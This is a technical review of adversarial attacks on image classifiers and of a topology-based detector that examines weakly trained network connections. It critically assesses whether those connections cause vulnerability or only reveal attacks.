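# Whether adversarial examples exploit weakly trained connections in neural networks, and whether internal signals can detect them

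## Adversarial examples, attacks and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a neural network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep image classifiers. A typical case involves VGG-19, a widely used image network, which can recognise a tiger cat in a photograph and then, after slight changes to the pixel values, label the same photograph a bus. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion attacks: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters what goes into it. (In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training.)

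Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob proposed in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) that the signals from adversarial inputs pass through weakly trained connections. They also built a detector that checks those connections for signs of an attack.

### The network and its training

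A feedforward network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every result. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Goibert and colleagues write the whole computation as

$$g(x)=\sigma_L(W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(W_1x))),$$

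where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $\sigma_l$ is the function that the layer applies. The number that leaves a neuron is its activation, and each weight is a connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer, $h(x)$, is the class with the highest score.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the weights, written together as $\theta$, in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of $N$ training examples:

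$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each update. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus the sum of its updates. If the updates are tiny or cancel out, the weight ends up near its starting value, but it still multiplies whatever activation reaches it.

Most networks have room for many such weights because they are over-parameterised, which Goibert and colleagues define as having more parameters than training examples. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attacks a small digit classifier whose layers add up to more than 300,000 weights, while the standard training set of digits has 60,000 images. Engineers can often prune such a network by setting most of its weights to zero, usually training the rest a little further, without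 losing accuracy. The clean task therefore evidently does not need all the weights. The surplus weights still contribute to the unpruned network's output, however, because they are rarely zero after ordinary training.

### How small is small

In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean input $x$ and succeeds if

$$h(x+\delta)\neq h(x)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

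The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. This attack is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must predict a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

Most papers measure the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and it stays small when the attacker makes many slight changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, so a bound on it limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change. The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. For example, images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation with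 an $L_\infty$ size of 0.3 and an $L_2$ size of 8.4.

The pixel scale matters as much as the norm. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 0.03, lets a mid-grey value of 128 move to anywhere between 120 and 136, a change viewers would normally miss in a photograph. A limit of 0.3 can turn black to dark grey and white to light grey, which makes the image look visibly smudged. Researchers accept limits of about that size on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used 0.25 and observed that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an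 attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

The norms stand in for a distance that nobody can compute directly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples in terms of a human annotator. The machine's label must change, the person's label must stay the same, and the distance between the two images is measured in the person's own feature space. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) is stricter and excludes visibly altered images, which would rule out some of the MNIST experiments. In contrast to those visible changes, Carlini and Wagner changed the answer of a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

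### How attackers find them

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a network's weights. Most attacks instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to change the input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

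The method moves every pixel up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that this crude attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, bringing the result back inside the permitted range after each one. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point near the clean image. When they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that researchers had come to regard PGD as a relatively weak attack.

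Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ stays positive until the class that the attacker wants has the highest score, and a search over $c$ balances the two terms. When they compared versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of $c$. Goibert and colleagues allowed 50 steps for each of 15 values. A search that short may stop before it reaches the smallest perturbation, so their results for this attack need not carry over to a fuller version of it.

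The Boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs no gradients. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes random steps that bring it closer to the clean image, keeping only those after which the label is still wrong. The perturbations are about as small as those of gradient methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the median squared change was 0.0000056 per pixel value, against 0.0000075 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, though on MNIST the Boundary attack did somewhat worse. The attack is a useful check on defences because a defender can defeat FGSM or PGD by hiding or flattening a network's gradients, without removing the adversarial examples.

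These methods assume different amounts of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, which is all the Boundary attack requires. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also covers attackers who know what defences are in place. The hardest case for a detector is this kind of informed attacker, who knows which detector is in use and shapes the perturbation to get past it.

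A black-box attacker can also use the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses full access to it to create adversarial examples, and submits them to the real target, as *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes. Transfer is far from certain, and *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* found it weaker between ImageNet networks than earlier work on MNIST had suggested. But it happens often enough that any account of adversarial examples has to explain it, including one based on the weakly trained connections of a particular network.

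### Adversarial training

The best-known way to make a network harder to fool is to train it on attacks. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, carried out with PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes the weight update as above, with $x_i+\delta_i$ in place of $x_i$. Because the weights keep changing, the training program has to generate new attacks throughout.

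Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with FGSM. On MNIST, at $\varepsilon=0.25$, it lowered the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large $\varepsilon$, a network trained only on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD.

Training on PGD examples works better but lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step white-box PGD attack and 87.3% of clean images. The same architecture trained normally reached 95.2% on clean images. Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. The network scored 50.0% against seven-step PGD examples made with its own gradients, 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when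 they came from a copy trained only on clean images. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the protection holds mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Scoring a detector

A detector tries to flag adversarial inputs without changing the network's answer. It gives each input a suspicion score, which an internal-signal detector computes from the network's activations, its gradients, or the routes by which a signal reaches the output. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs flagged.

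Suppose two detectors each sort 100 clean and 100 adversarial images into three levels of suspicion. They differ only in how they sort the adversarial images.

| Suspicion | Clean images (both detectors) | Adversarial images, detector A | Adversarial images, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Medium | 19 | 40 | 82 |
| Low | 80 | 20 | 13 |

If the operator flags only the images with high suspicion, the false positive rate is 1% for both, and the true positive rate is 40% for A and 5% for B. If the operator also flags those with medium suspicion, the false positive rate rises to 20% for both, and the true positive rate rises to 80% for A and 87% for B.

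The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC is also the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, both detectors have an AUC of 0.84, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches eight times as many attacks as B. The AUC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would accept, so the true positive rate at 1% false positives is a useful second figure when researchers report it.

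A detector's score also depends on its training data. A supervised detector trains on clean inputs and examples of a known attack. A clean-only detector, which Goibert and colleagues call unsupervised, learns what clean inputs look like and flags whatever departs from them. They consider supervised scores misleading because a defender cannot know in advance which attack will come. They compared the two kinds of training on an older detector, which uses the distances between an input's activations and those of its nearest neighbours. On PGD attacks against a classifier of house numbers, its AUC was 0.835 with supervised training and 0.776 with clean inputs alone. The 80% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but they saw a drop of about the same size in a second established detector.

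Goibert and colleagues claim that weakly trained connections are a source of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, and that the signal in those connections reveals an attack. Even a very high AUC would settle only the second claim. A perturbation that changes the network's answer must change its activations, and it could easily leave traces in weak connections while changing the answer through other connections. To show that weak connections cause the vulnerability, researchers have to remove or alter them and find that the network becomes harder to fool. Whether the signal detects attacks reliably enough to be useful is a separate question.

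## What makes a connection weakly trained, and why an attack might use it

Goibert and colleagues infer from the success of pruning that a small set of strong connections, which they call highway edges, carries the information from clean inputs. They hypothesize that adversarial inputs send a more diffuse signal through "under-optimized" edges that clean inputs do not use, and they describe these as "useless edges not well optimized during training". From this they conclude that the under-optimized edges are a source of the network's vulnerability to attack.

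The idea that adversarial signals are diffuse is older. Gebhart and Schrater extracted a subgraph of persistent connections for each input in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017). The subgraphs for adversarial images had many more edges and a lower average edge weight than those for clean images. But Gebhart and Schrater picked the edges by the signal each input produced, so their result doesn't show whether those edges were poorly trained.

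### The argument from surplus weights

Goibert and colleagues argue that the surplus weights in an over-parameterised network still contribute to its output after training. They cite work that links this surplus to overfitting and to sharply curved boundaries between classes. An attacker can then look for a perturbation that sends signal through the surplus weights, for example to raise the score of a wrong class. Goibert and colleagues expect attacks to usually work this way, because ordinary networks are over-parameterised and because, as they read earlier research, most attacks change the input in directions unrelated to the wrong class.

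Goibert and colleagues accept that some attacks could succeed even after pruning had removed all the under-optimised edges, because some perturbations exploit features that help to predict the class but break under small changes. Weakly trained connections can therefore be at most one source of the vulnerability. Elsewhere in the paper, they go further and conclude from a detection experiment on adversarially trained networks that all types of adversarial example use under-optimised edges.

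Many small weights might matter because their effects can add up. Suppose a neuron receives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 700 of them through weights of size 0.02 and 84 through weights of size 0.3. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the neuron's total. The small weights together add 700 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.4. On a clean image, their contributions would have mixed signs and largely cancel, so 1.4 could be a big change.

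However, the same perturbation adds 84 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.52 through the large weights. An attack that follows the gradient does not specifically target small weights, and changing a pixel has more effect through a large weight. If the weakly trained connections mostly have small weights, they can matter only because there are so many of them. Goibert and colleagues similarly suggest that under-optimised edges may harm robustness "because of their quantity".

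### What pruning shows

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one by pruning, they train the full network, set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, return the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. They repeat this cycle many times, typically removing about 20% of the remaining weights each round.

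On MNIST, a network with 266,000 weights still matched its original accuracy when only 3.6% of them, fewer than 10,000, remained. With 13.5% remaining, its accuracy was over 0.3 percentage points higher than the original. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the original much sooner, with about 21% remaining.

They also found winning tickets in small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but in deeper networks they had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Later versions of the method reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. According to *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the reasons for the method's success are still elusive. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports many empirical and theoretical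 confirmations, but lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems and notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard experimental setting.

These results show that a network can learn the task without the pruned weights. Goibert and colleagues' argument requires that the unpruned network does not use those weights on clean inputs. This does not follow from the results, because the remaining weights are retrained after each round of pruning and can take over what the pruned weights did.

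Frankle and Carbin's measurements of the unpruned network are more directly relevant. They compared each weight's value before and after training. The weights that later survived pruning had moved further than the others and were more likely to have moved away from zero. This fits the idea that training develops some connections and leaves the rest weakly trained. But Frankle and Carbin warn that their pruning method may produce this pattern, because it keeps the weights that are largest after training, and weights that grew are more likely to be among them. They also conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, which is close to the idea of highway edges.

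In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure but froze the removed weights at their random starting values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly worse, except at high pruning rates. Zhou and colleagues then froze a removed weight at zero if training had moved it towards zero, and at its starting value otherwise. This matched the original procedure at low pruning rates and beat it at high ones. When they reversed the rule and zeroed the weights that had moved away from zero, the networks did worse than when every removed weight was frozen at its starting value.

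They conclude that pruning works partly because it zeroes weights that training was already moving toward zero. Training may have shrunk these weights because the network did better without them, so "not well optimized" is a doubtful description of them.

Zhou and colleagues also found that weights can be useful without any training. They kept a network's random starting weights and learned only which ones to set to zero. They call a pattern of kept and zeroed weights a supermask if it lifts an untrained network above chance. With a learned mask and some rescaling, their MNIST network reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% when they trained the weights in the usual way. Their deepest CIFAR-10 network reached 76.3%, compared with 78.3%. Ordinary training doesn't select weights this way, so the weights it leaves unchanged may well be less useful. Still, a weight at its random starting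 value can help classify clean images, so a connection that training left alone isn't necessarily useless.

### An earlier account based on redundancy

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) had already explained adversarial examples as an abuse of redundancy in *One Bit Matters*. Their toy example is a small network that decides whether two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal. They add an irrelevant third input, $x_3$, and connect it to the network through two weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1. In eight of the nine possible settings, $x_3$ can make the network answer wrongly. The exception is when both weights are zero. This is close to the later hypothesis because the attack uses connections whose weights should be zero but are not.

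Their general theory, however, is about redundant features and not about surplus weights. They split a classifier into a feature extractor $T$ and a decision rule $g$, so that $f(x)=g(T(x))$. With $X$ as the input and $Y$ as the pattern to be recognised, they define redundancy as

$$R=H(T(X))-H(T_Y^{min}(X)).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how much information is needed to describe something, and $T_Y^{min}$ is the most compact set of features that keeps everything the input reveals about $Y$. The theorem concerns feature extractors that also keep all of that information. If a classifier using such an extractor has adversarial examples, its features are not the most compact ones possible. Redundancy would then be necessary for adversarial examples, but not sufficient.

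The proof replaces each adversarial input's features with those of a clean input, which lowers the entropy. But it includes no argument for its claim that the altered features still carry all the information relevant to $Y$. Even a valid proof would not establish the claim about weights, because a network with few weights can still extract redundant features.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on different proportions of adversarial examples. The more robust networks had lower entropy in the features of their last convolutional layer, as the theory predicts. But adversarial training could have changed robustness and entropy separately, so the experiment does not show that removing redundancy makes a network robust.

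Their account does better at explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same data should learn to suppress much the same irrelevant inputs, so they should share weaknesses. But which connections end up weakly trained depends partly on each network's random starting weights, so the hypothesis of Goibert and colleagues does not by itself explain why a perturbation that exploits one network's weak connections should also fool another.

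### The induced graph

To test their hypothesis, Goibert and colleagues need to measure how much signal an input sends through each connection. They draw the network as a graph in which neurons are the nodes and connections are the edges. Each input then gives the edges its own set of weights. Write $g_{l-1}(x)$ for the activations that enter layer $l$, with $g_0(x)=x$. The edge from neuron $u$ in layer $l-1$ to neuron $v$ in layer $l$ has the weight

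$$w^l_{u,v}(x)=\big|[g_{l-1}(x)]_u\times(W_l)_{v,u}\big|.$$

In the induced graph of an input $x$, the weight of each edge is the absolute value of the neuron's activation times the network weight. An activation of 2 and a network weight of −0.3 give an edge weight of 0.6. If ReLU has set a neuron's activation to zero, all its outgoing edges have weight zero for that input. A small network weight can still give a strong edge if the activation is large, since 30 × 0.02 is also 0.6. Edge weight therefore measures how much signal a connection carries for one input, not how well the connection was trained, which is the same for every input.

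The formula takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish signals that reinforce one another from signals that oppose one another. If one edge brings +0.6 to a neuron and another brings −0.6, they cancel and have no effect on the neuron's output, but the induced graph still shows two strong edges. The graphs of a clean and an adversarial input can therefore differ in ways that don't affect the network's answer.

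A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at many positions in an image, so Goibert and colleagues treat each use of a weight as a separate connection. A 2-by-2 grid fits in four positions on a 3-by-3 image, so its four weights become 16 connections. All copies of a weight have the same training history, so a criterion based on that history gives them the same score.

The full graph is very large even for a small network, so Goibert and colleagues keep only a fraction $q$ of the edges in each layer they analyse, choosing those that rank lowest on a measure of training. The choice does not depend on the input, so they can compare clean and adversarial inputs on the same connections. They keep 2.5% of the edges for MNIST and 5% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using all layers for both. For the house-number and CIFAR-10 networks, they keep 27.5% and 30%, using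 only the last convolutional and linear layers.

They picked the fractions that worked best in cross-validation. The cut-off is also relative to each layer, so even a thoroughly trained layer has a lowest 30%, and the connections in it are not necessarily poorly trained.

### Three ways to rank the weights

The ranking measures come from Zhou and colleagues, who compared nine rules for deciding which weights to prune. Each rule scores a weight based on its values before and after training, and pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores. Goibert and colleagues instead study those weights, using three different measures in different places.

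In the main experiments of the 2022 paper, the score is the magnitude increase, $|W|-|W^{init}|$, where $W$ is the weight's final value and $W^{init}$ is its starting value. An earlier poster by Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, *Detecting by Dissecting*, selected weights with a small $|W^{init}-W|$. Zhou and colleagues call this quantity movement, but the poster labels it "Magnitude Increase". For CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Goibert and colleagues used a pretrained network whose starting weights they did not have, so they ranked connections by final magnitude, $|W|$.

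The measures can disagree sharply, as four invented weights show.

| Weight | Before training | After training | Magnitude increase | Movement | Final magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| d | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Lowest half** | | | **a, d** | **b, d** | **a, b** |

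The three measures agree only that c, which grew twelvefold, is well trained. Weight b, which training barely changed, is the best example of an under-optimised connection in the ordinary sense, yet magnitude increase does not classify it as weakly trained. The same measure ranks a as the least trained, although a moved more than twenty times as far as b. Training cut a by nine-tenths, perhaps because the connection was harmful or unnecessary, but in that case a is not under-optimised.

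Weight d went from −0.20 to 0.20, which reversed its effect on the next neuron, but its magnitude increase is zero, the same as if it had never moved. Zhou and colleagues note that sign changes are the main difference between magnitude increase and movement. Their other experiments suggest that signs matter a great deal. When they gave the surviving weights of a pruned network new starting values, the network trained well only if each weight kept its original sign. With those signs kept, it trained well even when all the surviving weights in a layer started at the same magnitude.

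Keeping only a small fraction of edges makes the problem worse. A weight that training did not change has a magnitude increase of zero, and every weight that shrank scores lower. Unchanged weights can therefore be selected only when $q$ is larger than the share of weights that shrank. On MNIST, $q$ is 2.5%, and probably more than 2.5% of the weights in each layer shrank, in which case the selection contains no unchanged weights. The lowest scores also go to weights that started out large, because no weight can lose more magnitude than it started with.

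The name is partly defensible because many training programs use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If the task hardly uses a connection, the data do little to counter this pull, so the weight shrinks, and its shrinkage is a sign that the data did little to train it. But magnitude increase cannot separate these weights from those that the data pushed towards zero. An analyst would have to record the updates during training to tell them apart, and Goibert and colleagues leave the study of how these weights change to future work.

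"Under-optimised" therefore best describes weights that moved little during training, and only if their starting values were not already good. In slides for a talk about the 2022 paper, Goibert and colleagues define an under-optimised edge as one whose weight has not changed much during training. The paper's main experiments, however, examine connections that training failed to enlarge, including many that it shrank. The CIFAR-100 experiment examines connections that ended up small, regardless of how they changed during training. These groups may overlap considerably in a real network, since Frankle and Carbin found that weights selected for their large final size also tend to have moved further and grown more. But a result for one group may not hold for the others.

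### What the hypothesis predicts

If adversarial inputs use weakly trained connections and clean inputs do not, their induced graphs should differ on those connections. Goibert and colleagues test this by training detectors on the selected edges. This test is easy to pass because an attack could leave traces in weak connections however it causes the wrong answer. A stricter test would compare attacks with random noise of the same size, which should not produce the same pattern when it leaves the answer unchanged.

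Weakly trained connections should also reveal more about an attack than other connections do. A test of this has to run the detector once with weak edges and once with others, using the same number of edges from the same layers. Goibert and colleagues compared weak edges with random ones in the poster and with well-optimised ones in the 2022 paper, and they report better detection with the weak edges in both. These results are evidence about detection, not about the cause of the misclassification.

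If weak connections cause the vulnerability, removing them should improve robustness more than removing an equal number of other connections, at about the same clean accuracy. The poster states that pruning under-optimised edges improves robustness, while the 2022 paper lists the link between pruning and robustness as future work. The result may also depend on which measure of weakness is used to choose the connections. Removing connection a changes the trained network very little, because training had already reduced its weight to 0.05. Removing connection d takes away a weight four times as large, whose sign training had reversed.

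## Detecting attacks from the topology of weakly trained connections

Goibert and colleagues tested their hypothesis with a detector that uses only the weakly trained connections. For each image, it summarises how signal spreads through those connections and compares the result with summaries from clean images. It computes the summaries using persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks which parts of an object are connected at different scales.

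### From an image to a graph

The detector runs the image through the network and saves the activations that enter each layer under study. It also needs each layer's weights as a matrix. A fully connected layer already stores them in this form, but the program has to unroll the small grid of weights in a convolutional layer. Suppose the grid holds the weights 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the input is a 3-by-3 image with its pixels listed row by row. The unrolled matrix is

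$$\begin{bmatrix}10&20&0&30&40&0&0&0&0\\0&10&20&0&30&40&0&0&0\\0&0&0&10&20&0&30&40&0\\0&0&0&0&10&20&0&30&40\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row holds the weights for one position of the grid, with zeros for the pixels the grid does not cover there. The program does this once per network, because the weights are the same for every image.

Next, the program combines the weights with the activations to form the induced graph. It then keeps only the edges on the fixed list of weakly trained connections, which contains 2.5% to 30% of the edges in the layers studied.

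### From a graph to a persistence diagram

The program now rebuilds the graph by adding the remaining edges one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Topologists call such a sequence a filtration. An edge of weight $w$ appears at time $-w$.

At each moment, the graph consists of connected components, which are groups of neurons linked by the edges added so far. A component is born when an edge appears between two neurons that had no edges before. When a later edge joins two components, the younger one dies and the older one continues. A component that never merges into an older one has a death time of infinity. The persistence diagram has one point for each component, with its birth and death times as coordinates. The detector uses only this zero-dimensional diagram, not the higher-dimensional ones that track loops and cavities.

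A graph with four neurons and three edges shows how this works.

| Time | Edge added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | A–B | Component AB is born |
| −0.7 | C–D | Component CD is born |
| −0.2 | B–C | The components merge, and the younger one, CD, dies |

The diagram has the points (−0.7, −0.2) for CD and (−0.9, ∞) for AB. Suppose a perturbation increases the activation of neuron B, raising the edge B–C from 0.2 to 0.65 while the others stay the same. The components now merge much earlier, and the first point moves to (−0.7, −0.65). If B–C rose to 0.8, neuron C would join AB before the edge C–D appeared. CD would never exist as a separate component, and only the point (−0.9, ∞) would remain.

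A component is therefore born only at an edge that is stronger than every other edge touching it. The number of points in the diagram is the number of these local peaks, and the number of points at infinity is the number of separate pieces in the finished graph. Goibert and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to produce more points of both kinds, because a diffuse signal should form more separate peaks.

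The diagram does not record which neurons belong to a component, so two images can produce the same diagram through different parts of the network, as *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* points out. It also does not record edges between neurons that are already connected. The diagram depends on the strength of the signal as well as its pattern. Doubling every edge weight would leave the graph's shape unchanged but double every finite coordinate in the diagram.

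### From diagrams to a suspicion score

The detector must measure how different two diagrams are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total distance between partners when the points of one diagram are paired with those of the other. A point without a good partner can pair with the diagonal, where birth and death are equal. Finding the best pairing is slow for large diagrams, so Goibert and colleagues use the sliced-Wasserstein distance, which projects the points onto lines in many directions, finds the best pairing on each line by sorting, and averages the results. They used 50 directions and checked that this was enough by comparing it with larger numbers, such as 100.

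They turn the distance into a similarity score, or kernel. If $D(x)$ is the diagram of input $x$,

$$K(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{SW(D(x),D(x'))}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical diagrams have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The constant $\sigma$ controls how fast the similarity falls as the distance grows.

The last step is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning the boundary of a single group of examples. Goibert and colleagues explain in their slides that this SVM trains only on diagrams from clean inputs. It scores how well each new diagram fits the clean group, and the detector flags inputs with low scores.

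### Performance on four datasets

Goibert and colleagues trained LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained ResNets, which are deeper and have connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN. They attacked each network with PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Boundary attack, and kept only the adversarial examples that fooled it. The clean images in the test were not the originals of the attacked ones, so the detector could not benefit from seeing two versions of the same picture.

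They compared the detector with two established detectors that also use activations. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates how many directions the data vary in around an input, using the distances to its nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for a class. The table shows the AUCs on SVHN for PGD attacks with ε = 0.01, with 80% confidence intervals in brackets.

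| Detector | Trained on clean inputs only | Trained on clean and adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 (0.851–0.902) | 0.884 (0.858–0.910) |
| LID | 0.776 (0.744–0.817) | 0.835 (0.799–0.870) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 (0.664–0.748) | 0.772 (0.737–0.811) |

The new detector beat LID by almost 0.1 when both trained only on clean examples. When they could also train on PGD examples, the gap shrank to about 0.05 and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the new detector's advantage therefore comes from needing less information about the attack, which is useful in practice.

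Goibert and colleagues show the other results only as charts. Their detector had the highest AUC on all four datasets and against all three attacks, except for a tie on CIFAR-10. They note that LID and Mahalanobis scored lower here than in earlier papers, which mostly used supervised training. The original tests of the Mahalanobis detector also used PGD perturbations much larger than the stated ε, which was the size of a single step.

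The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test images, because Goibert and colleagues computed them by resampling images for a fixed detector. Retraining the network from other random starting weights would change which connections are weakly trained, and the intervals do not measure how much the AUC would change as a result.

The tuning also weakens the claim that the detector needs no knowledge of attacks. Goibert and colleagues chose the fraction of edges by cross-validation, as they did the settings for LID and Mahalanobis. Finding the setting that detects attacks best normally requires examples of attacks, even if the SVM trains on clean images. But the exact fraction may not matter much. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 0.05, small fractions gave almost the same AUC as larger ones, while computing time grew in proportion to the fraction.

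### Other attacks and networks

The detector also worked against the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients. Goibert and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector's success does not depend on hidden or flattened gradients. In another black-box test, they created adversarial examples on separately trained LeNets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then gave the original networks the examples that had fooled those LeNets. The results were similar to those for direct attacks, and the detector again did better than LID and Mahalanobis.

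This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks succeed by exploiting weak connections. The attack could not aim at the target network's weakly trained connections, yet it still left traces in them. The images were also selected only for fooling the other network, so the target may have classified some of them correctly. If the detector flagged those too, it was responding to the perturbation rather than to a misclassification.

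Goibert and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks. These resist ordinary attacks, so the attacks that still succeed may be unusual. The new detector performed almost as well on these networks as on ordinary ones, while LID and Mahalanobis got worse. Their claim that all types of adversarial example use under-optimised edges is based on this experiment, which used only PGD attacks.

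The detector did much worse on CIFAR-100. It clearly beat LID on PGD attacks, but Goibert and colleagues report that both methods were almost unable to tell clean from adversarial inputs for the Carlini-Wagner and Boundary attacks. They had chosen the detector's settings separately for each attack, which a defender could not do without knowing which attack to expect.

Both of these attacks are designed to minimize the perturbation, whereas PGD can use the full size that ε allows. A detector that responds mainly to the size of the disturbance would show the same pattern. However, the experiment also used 100 classes instead of ten and selected edges by final magnitude, so it cannot show whether the detector failed because the task was harder or the criterion was worse.

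### Whether weak connections are more informative

To find out how much the topology contributes, Goibert and colleagues built a simpler detector, Raw Graph, which skips the persistence diagram and gives the SVM a long list of the selected edge weights. It was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis on the LeNets but did poorly on more complex networks and attacks. The selected edges evidently carry information about attacks even without topology, and the diagram makes that information easier to use. The comparison somewhat favours the diagram, though, because the researchers tuned the fraction of edges for the diagram method and reused it for Raw Graph.

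They also tried detectors that only count the points in the diagram, either all of them or just those at infinity. Counting worked as well as the full method in the two simplest settings but not on CIFAR-10, so the positions of the points must matter there.

These tests show that weakly trained connections carry information about attacks, but the way the induced graph is built almost guarantees this. Each edge weight is an activation multiplied by a fixed number. If an attack raises a neuron's activation by half, every edge leaving that neuron grows by half, however well trained it is. The weak edges therefore add no information beyond what is already in the activations. Selecting edges only changes how much each neuron counts in the summary and which neurons the graph connects.

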